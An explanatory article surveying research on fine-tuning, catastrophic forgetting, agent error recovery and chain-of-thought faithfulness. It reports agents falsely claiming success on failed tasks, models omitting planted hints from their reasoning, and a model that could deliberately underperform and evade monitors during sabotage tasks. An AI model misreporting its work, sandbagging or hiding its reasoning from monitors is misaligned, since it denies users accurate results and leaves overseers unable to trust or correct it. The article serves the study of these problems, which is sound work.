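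*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) compares fine-tuned models of 360 million to 3 billion parameters with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at identifying relationships between people, places and other entities in a text. According to its title, the small models "rival" the large ones. The smallest needs only about 0.6 GB of graphics memory, so it can run on an ordinary computer. But the large models received only instructions, and a few worked examples might have improved their results.

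A developer can also combine a large language model with a small fine-tuned one. Mathur, Popuri and colleagues (2026), in *Best of Both Worlds*, sorted survey responses at Walmart into 16 categories. GPT-3.5 took six hours for 10,000 responses, while a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small model for classifying text, took 12 minutes. Using both gave the best results, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 97.5 percent, at 4.4 percent of the cost of running GPT-3.5 alone. GPT-3.5 is long out of date and newer models have different speeds and prices, but the same approach could work with them.

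### Forgetting

Changing a model's weights for one task can make it worse at others, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Testing only the trained task won't reveal this. For example, a bank that fine-tunes a model to classify complaints may see accuracy on that task rise without noticing that the model has become worse at arithmetic.

How much a model forgets depends partly on the type of training. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared supervised and reinforcement learning by training models on the same prompts and measuring how far their scores fell on established tests of other abilities. Because a higher learning rate can increase both the speed of learning and the amount of forgetting, the study trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs from each method. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting for the same improvement on the new task. The difference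 was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised training came with a sharp decline in other abilities.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning and did as well or better on the new task. They tested Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic.

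The likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers. Suppose a model solves a type of problem in its own style 20 percent of the time and in a textbook's style 1 percent of the time, and otherwise fails. Reinforcement learning can teach it to solve every such problem in its own style. Supervised training on the textbook teaches it to solve them all in the textbook's style, which moves the model much further from where it started. The usual measure of this drift, the KL divergence, is ln(1/0.2), or 1.6, for reinforcement learning and ln(1/0.01), or 4.6, for supervised training.

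*RL's Razor* reports that this drift predicts how much a model forgets. Chen and colleagues found that the protection against forgetting came from training on the model's own outputs, not from the explicit penalty on drift that many reinforcement learning methods include. These findings are compatible because a model that learns from its own answers can stay close to its starting point without a penalty.

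Drift may not fully explain forgetting, though. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on scientific questions. Supervised training disrupted more of the internal circuits behind the model's earlier abilities than reinforcement learning did, and the drift in the model's outputs didn't fully predict the forgetting. Supervised training also learned the new task faster. This conflicts somewhat with the result of Chen and colleagues, who found no such disadvantage for reinforcement learning on the new task, but the newer result comes from a single small model.

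A developer who has worked examples but no automatic checker can't easily switch to reinforcement learning. The standard remedy for forgetting is *replay*, which mixes some of the model's earlier training data into the new data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replay greatly reduced forgetting. A low learning rate can also reduce it, but training then takes many more steps. Replay let the researchers use a high learning rate and finish sooner.

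Most developers don't have the original training data, but they can use the model to generate a substitute before they change it. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this with Nemotron 3 Super, an open model whose later training data are public. The developers reused some of those data and added the unmodified model's answers to chat prompts, generated with and without reasoning. They could choose prompts for the abilities they most wanted to keep.

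In Double-Checker, the 7B model's average score over all five tests fell from 61.9 to 52.8 percent when Xu and colleagues left out the small number of ordinary solutions and trained it only on critiques. They believe the model lost some of its ability to solve problems directly.

### Effects on safety and truthfulness

Fine-tuning can also weaken safety behaviour that the original developer trained into the model, such as refusing to help with a crime. Both *Forgetting in Language Models* and the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* list damage to safety as a possible effect, and the latter also mentions misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. This is harder to notice than a loss of arithmetic ability, because someone who fine-tunes a model to summarise invoices has no reason to test it on dangerous requests, and its accuracy on invoices does not show how it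 would respond to them.

Replay preserves only the behaviors its data covers. The Jupiter-N developers generated data for abilities such as chat, following instructions and reasoning. To preserve refusals with replay, a developer would have to include harmful requests with the original model's refusals, then compare the original and fine-tuned models on requests that weren't in the training data.

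Supervised training may also make a model less truthful, because it rewards matching the example whether or not the model had any basis for the answer. If many examples contain facts that are new to the model, it could learn to give confident details even when it has no basis for them. Developers can check for this by asking the model questions it can't answer, before and after training, and counting how often it makes something up. If facts change often or are new to the model, supplying them in the prompt avoids the problem and makes them easier to update.

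## Studies of error recovery in agents

An agent acts through tools, so its mistakes can change what happens next, while a wrong answer to a math problem has no effect until someone uses it. If an agent opens the wrong file at step 3, it may edit that file at step 4 and email it to a client at step 5. *Recoverability Has a Law* (Vuddanti and Chittiprolu, 2026) describes how a single malformed tool response can similarly cause errors throughout a chain of actions.

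Simple arithmetic shows how much recovery matters. Suppose an agent makes an error at each step with probability e and fixes each error with probability q. If the steps are independent, a run of n steps ends without an unresolved error with probability

(1 − e(1 − q))ⁿ.

If an agent makes an error on 5 percent of steps, its chance of completing 20 steps with no unresolved error is 36 percent if it never recovers, 67 percent if it fixes 60 percent of its errors, and 90 percent if it fixes 90 percent. This calculation assumes that steps are independent, which real steps aren't. An unresolved error can make later steps harder, so the calculation is probably too optimistic for agents that rarely recover.

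An agent can't undo some actions, such as sending an email. However, its environment often provides external feedback, such as an error code or a screenshot of the wrong page, which is usually missing when a model is prompted to critique its own output.

An agent that makes an error normally has to notice it and repair it before finishing the task. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent searching for a flight on Delta's website. At step 3 the agent selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it typed "SEA" there. It noticed the problem at step 5 but didn't get back to Delta's site until step 8, and it still had to finish the search.

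### How often agents recover without help

In October 2026, Duan and colleagues published ReInBench, a collection of 1,259 traces with 1,403 errors. A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's reasoning, actions and observations. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors, or 52 percent, without outside help. Two language models independently marked the errors, and three researchers then checked every label. The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts.

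| Model and type of task | Traces | Errors | Recovered | Recovery rate | Unresolved errors per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 304 | 588 | 268 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, computer use | 339 | 343 | 226 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5, computer use | 343 | 271 | 165 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 201 | 66 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from a larger share of its errors than Kimi K2.5, but Kimi made fewer errors, so it left slightly fewer unresolved. Recovery rate alone therefore doesn't show which agent is more reliable.

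On tasks where all three computer-use models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8 percent of its errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4 percent and Kimi K2.5 from 52.7 percent, so the difference between the two Claude models isn't due to different tasks. GPT-5's low rate is harder to interpret because GPT-5 worked on different tasks with different agent software. Its traces also contain no screenshots, so the annotators may have missed some recoveries. All four models are older than today's leading ones.

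When agents did recover, they usually did so quickly, with a median of two steps for computer use and three for web tasks, though the slowest recovery took 78 steps. They typically noticed the error after about one step, but the time needed to repair it varied more. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent gave no visible sign of having noticed the error. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages without learning anything new, then choose the right product. A monitor that looks only for explicit admissions of error would miss such cases.

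### Whether one recovery helps with the next

Duan and colleagues also paired each error an agent had recovered from with every later error in the same trace. The agent recovered 76.0 percent of the time when the later error was of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field again, and 47.5 percent of the time when it was of a different type.

They interpret this as evidence that agents benefit from their earlier experience. But agents had resolved the earlier error in all 613 pairs, so there is no comparison with agents that had failed to fix the same type of error before. Some types of error may be easier to fix. Suppose agents learn nothing from experience, fix 90 percent of wrong-field errors and 20 percent of wrong-file errors, and encounter both types equally often. Most of the errors they fix are then wrong-field errors, so a later error of the same type is also likely to be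 easy to fix. These agents would recover from 77 percent of later errors of a type they had already fixed, compared with 55 percent of errors overall.

The 200 same-type pairs also show that the agent often made the same kind of mistake again after recovering from it. It may have learned to leave the wrong field but not how to choose the right one.

Recovering from every error was strongly associated with completing the task. Among 727 traces with at least one error, agents completed the task in 60.0 percent of those where they recovered from every error, 20.6 percent of those where they recovered from none, and 18.0 percent of those where they recovered from only some. When agents recovered from every error but still failed, they may have run out of steps or left part of the task undone.

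These figures don't show how much recovery raises the chance of success. On an easy task, an agent is more likely both to fix its errors and to complete the task. The number of errors also matters, because an agent that makes one error needs only one repair to count as fully recovered, whereas an agent can recover from "some" errors only if it makes at least two. A causal test would copy a run at the point where an error occurs, correct the error in one copy and leave the other unchanged.

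### A small model that rarely recovers

In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) found much lower recovery rates for the small open model Qwen3-8B. They tested it on BFCL-v3, which requires function calls over several turns, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service conversations. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged which steps were wrong and whether the agent later corrected them. It was instructed to count a correction only if the trace showed that the error or its effects were gone.

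| Qwen3-8B | BFCL-v3 | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one error | 79.4% | 96.0% |
| Steps with an error | 16.3% | 28.7% |
| Wrong steps later corrected | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Runs with errors in which the agent corrected all of them | 18.0% | 3.4% |

On τ²-bench, nearly every run contained at least one error, and the agent almost never corrected every error in a run. Complete recovery was rare largely because of the number of errors. If an agent has a 17.5 percent chance of correcting each wrong step, independent of the others, it will correct both of two wrong steps only about 3 percent of the time.

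Model size may explain part of the difference from ReInBench, but the two measures aren't directly comparable. Li and Cai count individual wrong steps, while Duan and colleagues count repeated failed attempts to fix the same problem as one error. The tasks and the checks on the labels also differ.

### Experiments with injected tool failures

Agents also have to deal with tools that fail. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on nine public benchmarks and found errors in 24,510 of 177,700 tool responses, or 14 percent. The agents probably caused some of these errors themselves, since an invalid request also returns an error.

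An experiment can control this by causing the failure deliberately. In the main test of PALADIN, Vuddanti and colleagues used simulated tools and inserted one failure, such as a timeout or an unreadable response, at a chosen point in the task. They compared six conditions on four models:

- an untrained model
- a model fine-tuned only on successful runs
- a model fine-tuned on pairs of faulty and corrected tool calls
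- an untrained model in a critique loop based on CRITIC
- a model fine-tuned on recoveries that also used PALADIN's lookup in its bank of example failures
- the same model without the lookup

The table gives the share of failures from which each agent recovered.

| Model | Untrained | Successful runs | Corrected calls | Critique loop | Recovery training and lookup | Recovery training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
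| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 32.8% | 65.9% | 76.3% | 89.7% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.7% | 33.5% | 73.7% | 81.7% | 94.7% | 73.3% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 51.4% | 87.2% | 89.9% | 96.1% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 49.2% | 56.3% | 63.4% | 79.8% | 48.6% |

Combining recovery training with the lookup worked best for every model. Without the lookup, recovery training did worse than the critique loop for all four. It also did no better than training on corrected calls, a simpler method. For Llama, it did no better than training only on successful runs.

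The critique loop received help that standard CRITIC doesn't provide, so this result doesn't show that critique loops beat fine-tuning. When the critic found an error, the agent, which had not been fine-tuned, could choose from a set of ready-made recovery actions instead of working out its own, with up to three attempts per error. Vuddanti and colleagues gave the loop these recovery instructions only 70 percent of the time, to approximate CRITIC's partial access to outside information. The fine-tuned model received no recovery instructions.

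The experiment did not test an untrained model with full access to the lookup, which would show how much training adds once the agent has good instructions. The instructions seem to matter a great deal, since the loop raised Gemma's recovery rate by 53 points without any training. In Li and Cai's tests, Qwen3-8B's overall score fell from 39.6 to 38.6 when they gave it a CRITIC loop. The benchmarks and measures differ, but this drop is consistent with the ready-made actions accounting for much of the loop's success in PALADIN.

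Another weakness is that GPT-5 simulated the tools, wrote the training repairs and graded the results. Its grading guidelines specified the expected recovery strategies, so a model trained on GPT-5's repairs may have earned credit partly for matching those strategies.

Vuddanti and colleagues also report strong results on types of failure that weren't in the bank of examples. But the percentages are largely the same as those for the main test, so they provide little separate evidence that the method generalises.

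A high recovery rate didn't guarantee success here either. With the critique loop, AM-Thinking recovered from 89.9 percent of failures but completed only 62.0 percent of tasks.

### Training agents on their own mistakes

Training on successful runs gives a model few examples of what to do after a failure. Zhang and Shou (2026), in *ReGRPO*, describe an agent that learns to find the text on a receipt and then read it. If the layout shifts slightly, the agent may select the wrong area and get back no text. The training data contain no examples of selecting a larger area and trying again. Ordinary reinforcement learning is also inefficient here, because a single final score doesn't show where the error occurred.

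Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Failure makes the agent stronger*, note that models tend to repeat a failed call instead of correcting it. They introduced errors into correct tool calls and trained models to explain the error before making a new call. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on multi-turn BFCL-v3 tasks from 16.3 to 20.8 percent. Two annotators spent 18 days editing the explanations for about 5,000 training examples.

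ReflectPO, the method of Li and Cai, uses the mistakes that the model makes during training:

1. The model attempts the same task eight times.
2. Software looks for places where one attempt took a different path from another and did worse, or where the model went round in a loop.
3. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, writes a hint about what to reconsider.
4. The software restores the environment to a saved state after the mistake, and the model continues from there with the hint.
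5. The new actions earn a positive training signal if the result is better than that of the original attempt. The training update leaves out the hint, so the model learns to recover without it.

They compared this method with several others, including Reinforce++, a standard form of reinforcement learning.

| Qwen3-8B | BFCL-v3 | τ²-bench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 41.8 | 33.6 | 39.6 |
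| CRITIC loop | 40.4 | 33.4 | 38.6 |
| Reinforce++ | 43.5 | 35.1 | 41.3 |
| ReflectPO | 48.1 | 37.4 | 45.4 |

ReflectPO raised the overall score by 5.8 points. Reinforce++ had barely changed the share of wrong steps that the model later corrected, and with ReflectPO that share was only 2.5 points higher, so the model still left most of its errors uncorrected. Much of the improvement probably came from making fewer errors. About half of the advantage over Reinforce++ didn't depend on the recovery runs, because a version that only changed how training assigned credit to individual steps scored 43.2.

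Dong and colleagues report larger gains with Agent-Reflex, which trains a model in 557 simulated environments where tools sometimes fail and users sometimes correct the agent. Qwen3-8B's average score on five benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 58.6, compared with 44.7 for the prompted method Reflexion. Another method that trains in simulated environments but doesn't draw lessons from failures reached 53.6, so training in such environments explains most of the increase, and Agent-Reflex's advantage over that method is about five points.

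On a benchmark with deliberately unreliable tools and users, Agent-Reflex raised the score from 12.3 to 29.1, but the agent was still vulnerable to tool failures. On τ²-bench, its success rate fell from 62.1 to 38.4 percent when the tools became unreliable, a relative loss of 38 percent, compared with 46 percent for the untrained model. Stronger models also have trouble with unreliable tools. GPT-5.2 fell from 81 to 61 percent, a relative loss of about 25 percent.

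### Waiting or intervening

A person or program monitoring an agent can interrupt it as soon as an error occurs or give it a chance to recover. Interrupting too early wastes effort and may disrupt a recovery already under way. In the SELF-POT benchmark, regular self-reviews greatly reduced the number of workflows one agent completed, so constant checking isn't a safe default.

A simple rule makes the trade-off clearer. Let q be the probability that the agent recovers alone, D the cost if it doesn't, and C the cost of intervening. Waiting costs (1 − q)D on average. If an intervention always works, it pays to intervene when

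q < 1 − C/D.

Suppose an unresolved error costs $10 and an intervention costs $4. Intervening is then worthwhile if the model has less than a 60 percent chance of recovering on its own. At the average recovery rates in ReInBench, one would wait for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (66 percent) but intervene for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (46 percent). If an unresolved error costs $100 instead, the threshold rises to 96 percent, and one would intervene for both.

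Average recovery rates are a crude guide because some errors are much easier to fix than others. Duan and colleagues therefore built ReCoF, which predicts whether an agent will recover from a particular error. It bases each prediction on the task, the agent's last five steps and the available screenshots. In a test on 238 errors, it identified 59 to 75 percent of those that stayed unresolved, depending on the model. About 30 percent of its warnings concerned errors the agent later fixed.

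ReCoF's predictions were better than those from asking a language model directly, but only slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the advantage of 1.3 points on the main measure was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The test also gave ReCoF the step at which each error occurred. In practice, a monitor would have to detect the error first, and its mistakes would add to ReCoF's. Duan and colleagues didn't intervene in any runs, so it is unknown whether acting on the predictions would increase the number of tasks completed.

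The median recovery time is two or three steps, so for reversible tasks it is reasonable to wait a few steps and intervene if nothing has improved. Waiting is unsuitable when one of those steps could be a payment.

### When to retry, roll back, ask or stop

The right response to a failed action depends on why it failed and whether the agent can undo it. PALADIN, by Vuddanti and colleagues, includes a catalogue of common tool failures with a response for each.

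| Failure | Response |
|---|---|
| The request has the wrong format | Check the tool's documentation, correct the request and send it again |
| The service is overloaded or has a temporary fault | Wait longer after each attempt; for a server error, stop after three or four |
| The requested page doesn't exist | Check the address, then try another tool |
| The access key is invalid or missing | Stop and report the problem |
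| The user lacks permission | Stop and report the problem, without retrying |

Retrying makes sense when the cause of the error is temporary or the agent has changed something. Sending the same invalid request again achieves nothing. The catalogue recommends retrying after a timeout, but this is risky for actions with lasting effects. If a payment request times out, the payment may still have gone through, so the agent should check the account before it tries again, or it may pay twice.

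*Rolling back* is better when an error has already changed the environment. An agent that has overwritten the wrong spreadsheet should restore the old version before continuing, because later steps would otherwise build on the wrong data. ReflectPO and Agent-Reflex can return to an earlier state during training because their environments are simulated, but a deployed agent can do so only if its developer has provided backups or an undo function.

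*Asking a person* is most useful before an action that can't be undone, or when the instructions allow several interpretations. If a customer has two bookings and asks to cancel "the flight", the agent can't work out which one they mean by reasoning more, and a short question is far less trouble than canceling the wrong booking.

An agent should stop when it lacks permission, has run out of different things to try, or can't tell what state the environment is in. It should then report what it has completed, what failed and what it may have changed, so that a person can continue from there. If it keeps trying instead, it may add new errors.

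### False reports of success

A failed task is much worse if the agent reports that it succeeded. A customer who knows that the agent couldn't book a hotel can still book one, but if the agent reports a booking that doesn't exist, the customer may find out only on arrival. A false report also undermines other safeguards, because nobody intervenes in a task that appears to be finished, and other software may act on the result.

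Suppose Agent A completes 80 of 100 tasks and reports 15 of its 20 failures as successes, while Agent B completes 75 and reports only 2 of its 25 failures as successes. Agent A has the higher success rate, but 16 percent of its reported successes are false, compared with 3 percent for Agent B. A user of Agent A has to check all 95 reported successes to find the 15 false ones. Agent B fails more often, but its user knows about 23 of the 25 failures.

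For the PALADIN experiment, the table shows the percentage of failures that were falsely reported as successes (100 percent minus the catastrophic success rate), so lower figures are better.

| Model | Untrained | Successful runs | Critique loop | Recovery training and lookup | Recovery training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.0% | 31.6% | 26.7% | 17.5% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 43.5% | 32.1% | 12.9% | 5.4% | 31.1% |
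| AM-Thinking V1 | 39.8% | 19.2% | 18.7% | 11.4% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.4% | 34.5% | 28.2% | 19.3% | 42.6% |

Recovery training with the lookup reduced false reports the most, but still left between 5 and 19 percent. With recovery training but no lookup, three of the four models made more false reports than models trained only on successful runs, even though the training included examples of admitting failure. A developer can reduce the risk by checking the environment directly, for example by looking up the booking in the hotel's system before telling the customer that it exists.

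## Tests of whether written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

When an agent reports a booking that doesn't exist, its developer can look for the reason in the text the model wrote along the way. Chain-of-thought prompting and self-critique both produce such text, which is the main argument for calling them transparent. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought also treat it as a way to interpret the model, as do 16 of 42 in medical AI.

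Written reasoning helps only if it is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what determined the answer. A faithful chain can still be wrong. GPT-3.5's first attempt at the gift bags contained a mistaken step, but the $18 followed from that step, so the chain may have been faithful. Suppose instead that the prompt contains an answer key that gives $24. The model takes its answer from the key and writes 16 × 0.75 × 2 = 24 to support it. Every step is correct, but the chain doesn't mention the key. If the key had given $18, the same model might have written an equally fluent argument for $18.

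### Planting a hint

The standard test adds a hint to a question and checks whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 gave models prompts with biasing features, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the written explanations didn't mention them. In 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

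Young ran a similar test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered each question first without a hint, then with each hint in turn. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option, and a case counted only if the model switched to that option. Young then used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify whether the reasoning openly relied on the hint. The counts below leave out a sixth hint, which only changed the order of the options and so gave the model no text to mention.

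| Stage of the test | Count |
|---|---|
| Runs without a hint | 5,976 |
| Runs with a written hint | 29,880 |
| Answers that switched to the hinted option | 10,276 |
| Switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint | 7,161 |
| Switched answers whose reasoning didn't | 3,115 |

The written reasoning included what changed the answer in 7,161 of 10,276 cases (69.7 percent), so a reader would have missed it in about three cases out of ten.

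Young also classified the same cases with a second method, which searched for typical phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The two methods' results differed most for the cases involving the professor.

| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
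| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The phrase search accepted any chain of thought that said the professor believed something, while Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on the hint. A model that notes the professor's opinion and then builds a separate argument for the same option can therefore pass the phrase search but fail Sonnet 4's test. Such differences in criteria also make mention rates hard to compare across studies. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 percent in this study but 39 percent in Anthropic's, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the difference.

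Many users see only the final answer, which reveals much less than the reasoning does. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 responses that had followed a hint and searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for hint-related words.

| Where hint-related words appeared | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and visible answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
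| Visible answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the visible answers would have missed the hint in 67 percent of these responses. The figures are approximate because a word search misses paraphrases and can count words like "source" or "pattern" when they have nothing to do with the hint.

### Omissions and unfaithfulness

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that a chain that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since a short text can't list everything that affected an answer. Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models, and in at least 80 percent of the cases where a hint changed the answer, the chain didn't mention it. They then trained the models to unlearn one reasoning step at a time from the chains that omitted the hint, and counted a chain as faithful if losing any step changed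 the model's answer. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains they could examine passed. A later version of the paper adds reasoning models and again finds that many chains that fail the hint test pass other tests.

This shows that the chains often contain relevant reasoning, but the test sets a low standard. A chain passes if a single step affects the answer, even if the chain leaves out the hint that decided it.

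Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains per question. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it was close to 90 percent for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50 percent for two Llama models. They interpret the increase as a sign that the chains are incomplete. But if each chain had only a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, 16 independent chains would include at least one mention 89 percent of the time. A user normally reads one chain, so the rate for a single chain matters more. When the hint came from metadata or visual markers, sampling more chains hardly raised the chance of a mention.

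### Deleting steps

Another approach is to change the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short, reworded and added mistakes to chains written by Claude models. According to Young, they found that the answer depended much more on the chain in some tasks than in others.

A model that can solve the gift-bag problem without written steps will still reach $24 after someone deletes them, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the steps were misleading. Strong models may therefore look unfaithful on easy questions just because they don't need the steps. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a 2024 paper that retests Lanham and colleagues' measure, refers to this kind of problem in its title.

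Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, help to explain why the tests disagree. They define three properties of a faithful chain, where P is the prompt, C the chain and A the answer:

- *Sufficiency*: H(A | C) is low. Someone who reads only the chain has little uncertainty about the answer.
- *Completeness*: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. Once the chain is known, the prompt provides almost no further information about the answer.
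- *Necessity*: A depends causally on C. Changing the chain changes the answer.

Deleting steps from a chain of thought tests whether they are necessary to the answer. A hint test is meant to reveal whether the chain is incomplete, as when a model works out $24 in the chain but answers $18 because of a note in the prompt. Completeness formally requires that the chain alone predict the answer. An invented argument that ends in the hinted answer would meet that condition, so a formal measure of completeness can't replace checking whether the chain mentions the hint.

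Measures of different properties of written reasoning can rank models in opposite orders. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 percent of cases, and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3 percent. But when they blocked each model's access to its chain of thought while it answered, Qwen's answers shifted less than the other model's, which would make its chains look less necessary.

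### Resampling from each step

Deleting part of the reasoning leaves the model with a text that it would never have written. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid this by keeping the text intact up to a given step and letting the model continue from there 50 times. The share of continuations that reach the original answer is the value, V. A step's importance, which they call its advantage, is V after the step minus V before it.

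In one geometry problem, the model made two remarks about possible errors that look equally important to a reader. The first, that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, changed nothing. When it later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, the probability of reaching its final answer, which was correct, rose from about 52 to 94 percent.

In September 2026, Du and colleagues reported how well language models can identify the important steps from the text. They counted a step as important if it very probably changed the value by more than 10 points. Only 1.8 percent of steps did so in the main test, which used mathematics solutions from Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off. Other Qwen models, with up to 32 billion parameters, rated the steps, and each was scored on how well its ratings placed important steps ahead of the rest. Because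 the estimates of importance contain random error, even a perfect model would score only about 0.6. The best model without special training scored about a ninth of that. Fine-tuning helped, but mostly for solutions that ended in a wrong answer.

| Fine-tuned judges | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.28 to 0.30 | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| Score of a perfect judge | About 0.6 | 0.51 to 0.64 |
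| Share of the top 0.5% of rated steps that were important | 55% to 60% | 8% to 16% |

For right answers, at least 84 percent of the steps that these judges rated highest weren't important by this measure. The judges did better on wrong answers, but that may overstate their ability, because the decisive step was often the line that gave the answer, which is easy to spot.

A logically necessary step can also have an advantage of zero. If every continuation would contain the same multiplication, writing it down doesn't change the probability of the answer. The experiment therefore shows that readers can't reliably tell from the text which steps changed the outcome, at least in the solutions of small models, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is false.

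Du and colleagues also combined resampling with a hint. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking on, 100 stories in which most people think the author behaved badly, and added a cue that the author did nothing wrong. The share of responses with at least one important step fell from 58 percent without the cue to 15 percent with it, and the model agreed with the cue 95 percent of the time. The cue had usually determined the answer before the first step, even if the chain later mentioned the cue and would therefore count as faithful in a hint test. However, each continuation included new reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have answered without reasoning.

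### Monitoring without full faithfulness

For many purposes, written reasoning can be useful even if it is incomplete. A bank that wants to stop an agent from making an unauthorised payment needs the plan to appear in the text, but not everything else that influenced the agent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) suggests that the plan might appear because reinforcement learning typically rewards the final answer and shapes the reasoning only indirectly. The reasoning may therefore contain signs of an intention to misbehave that training discourages in the answer.

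The best evidence comes from METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave three models math problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. A right answer therefore showed that the model had used the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, and others required a calculation. A clue counted as requiring written reasoning if the model gave the clue's solution a probability of 1 percent or less when it had to answer immediately.

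METR examined 21,272 runs with clues of this harder kind and found only three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of working it out. Accepting either one is more lenient than the usual hint test, which accepts only a mention. By the stricter standard, the models weren't reliably faithful even with complex clues.

METR then had o3, an OpenAI model, read the problem and the reasoning without seeing the clue. It detected 99.3 percent of the runs that had used a clue and correctly identified 96.2 percent of those that hadn't. Detection was about as good for clues so simple that the tested model didn't need to write anything to understand them. Reasoning can evidently reveal that something is wrong without the model explicitly admitting it, for example when an answer to a hard problem appears with no derivation.

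With a false alarm rate of 3.8 percent, most of the detector's flags would be wrong if the behaviour were rare. If one run in 1,000 involved the behaviour a company is looking for, then among 100,000 runs the detector would catch 99 of the 100 real cases and also flag about 3,800 harmless runs. Only about one flag in 39 would be real. The detector would be useful for choosing which runs to check further, but not for deciding automatically that an agent has misbehaved.

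METR also had to use an unusual prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often. The results held up under modest attempts to prompt the models to obscure their reasoning, but all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Written reasoning has become less informative in at least one newer model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 3, 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected and sometimes evade monitors during sabotage tasks. According to The Stack, the change is described in the model's documentation as a "substantial decrease".

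These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary text, and it reports that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. Still, it concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

Astra uses looped transformers, which run some of their layers several times before producing a token. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies taking the technique further. METR found that the reasoning was most informative when the model needed to write it down. A model that can do more computation before each token should need to write less, so its written reasoning might be less informative.

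### Whether the stated fault causes the revision

In a self-critique loop, the fault a model describes may not be what caused it to revise its answer, even though the critique seems to explain the change. A wrong critique can also cause a revision, as GPT-3.5's critique of its gift-bag answer probably did.

A model can also correct an error without mentioning it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (March 2026), Phan, Nguyen and colleagues inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four open models and let them continue. In one case, the model's reasoning carried the error through to a conclusion of $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18.

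On GSM8K problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models gave the right answer in 55 to 78 percent of cases without correcting an error in the written reasoning. They corrected the error explicitly in fewer than 6 percent. Qwen3-4B corrected it explicitly in 42.7 percent of cases and gave the right answer without correcting it in 20.1 percent.

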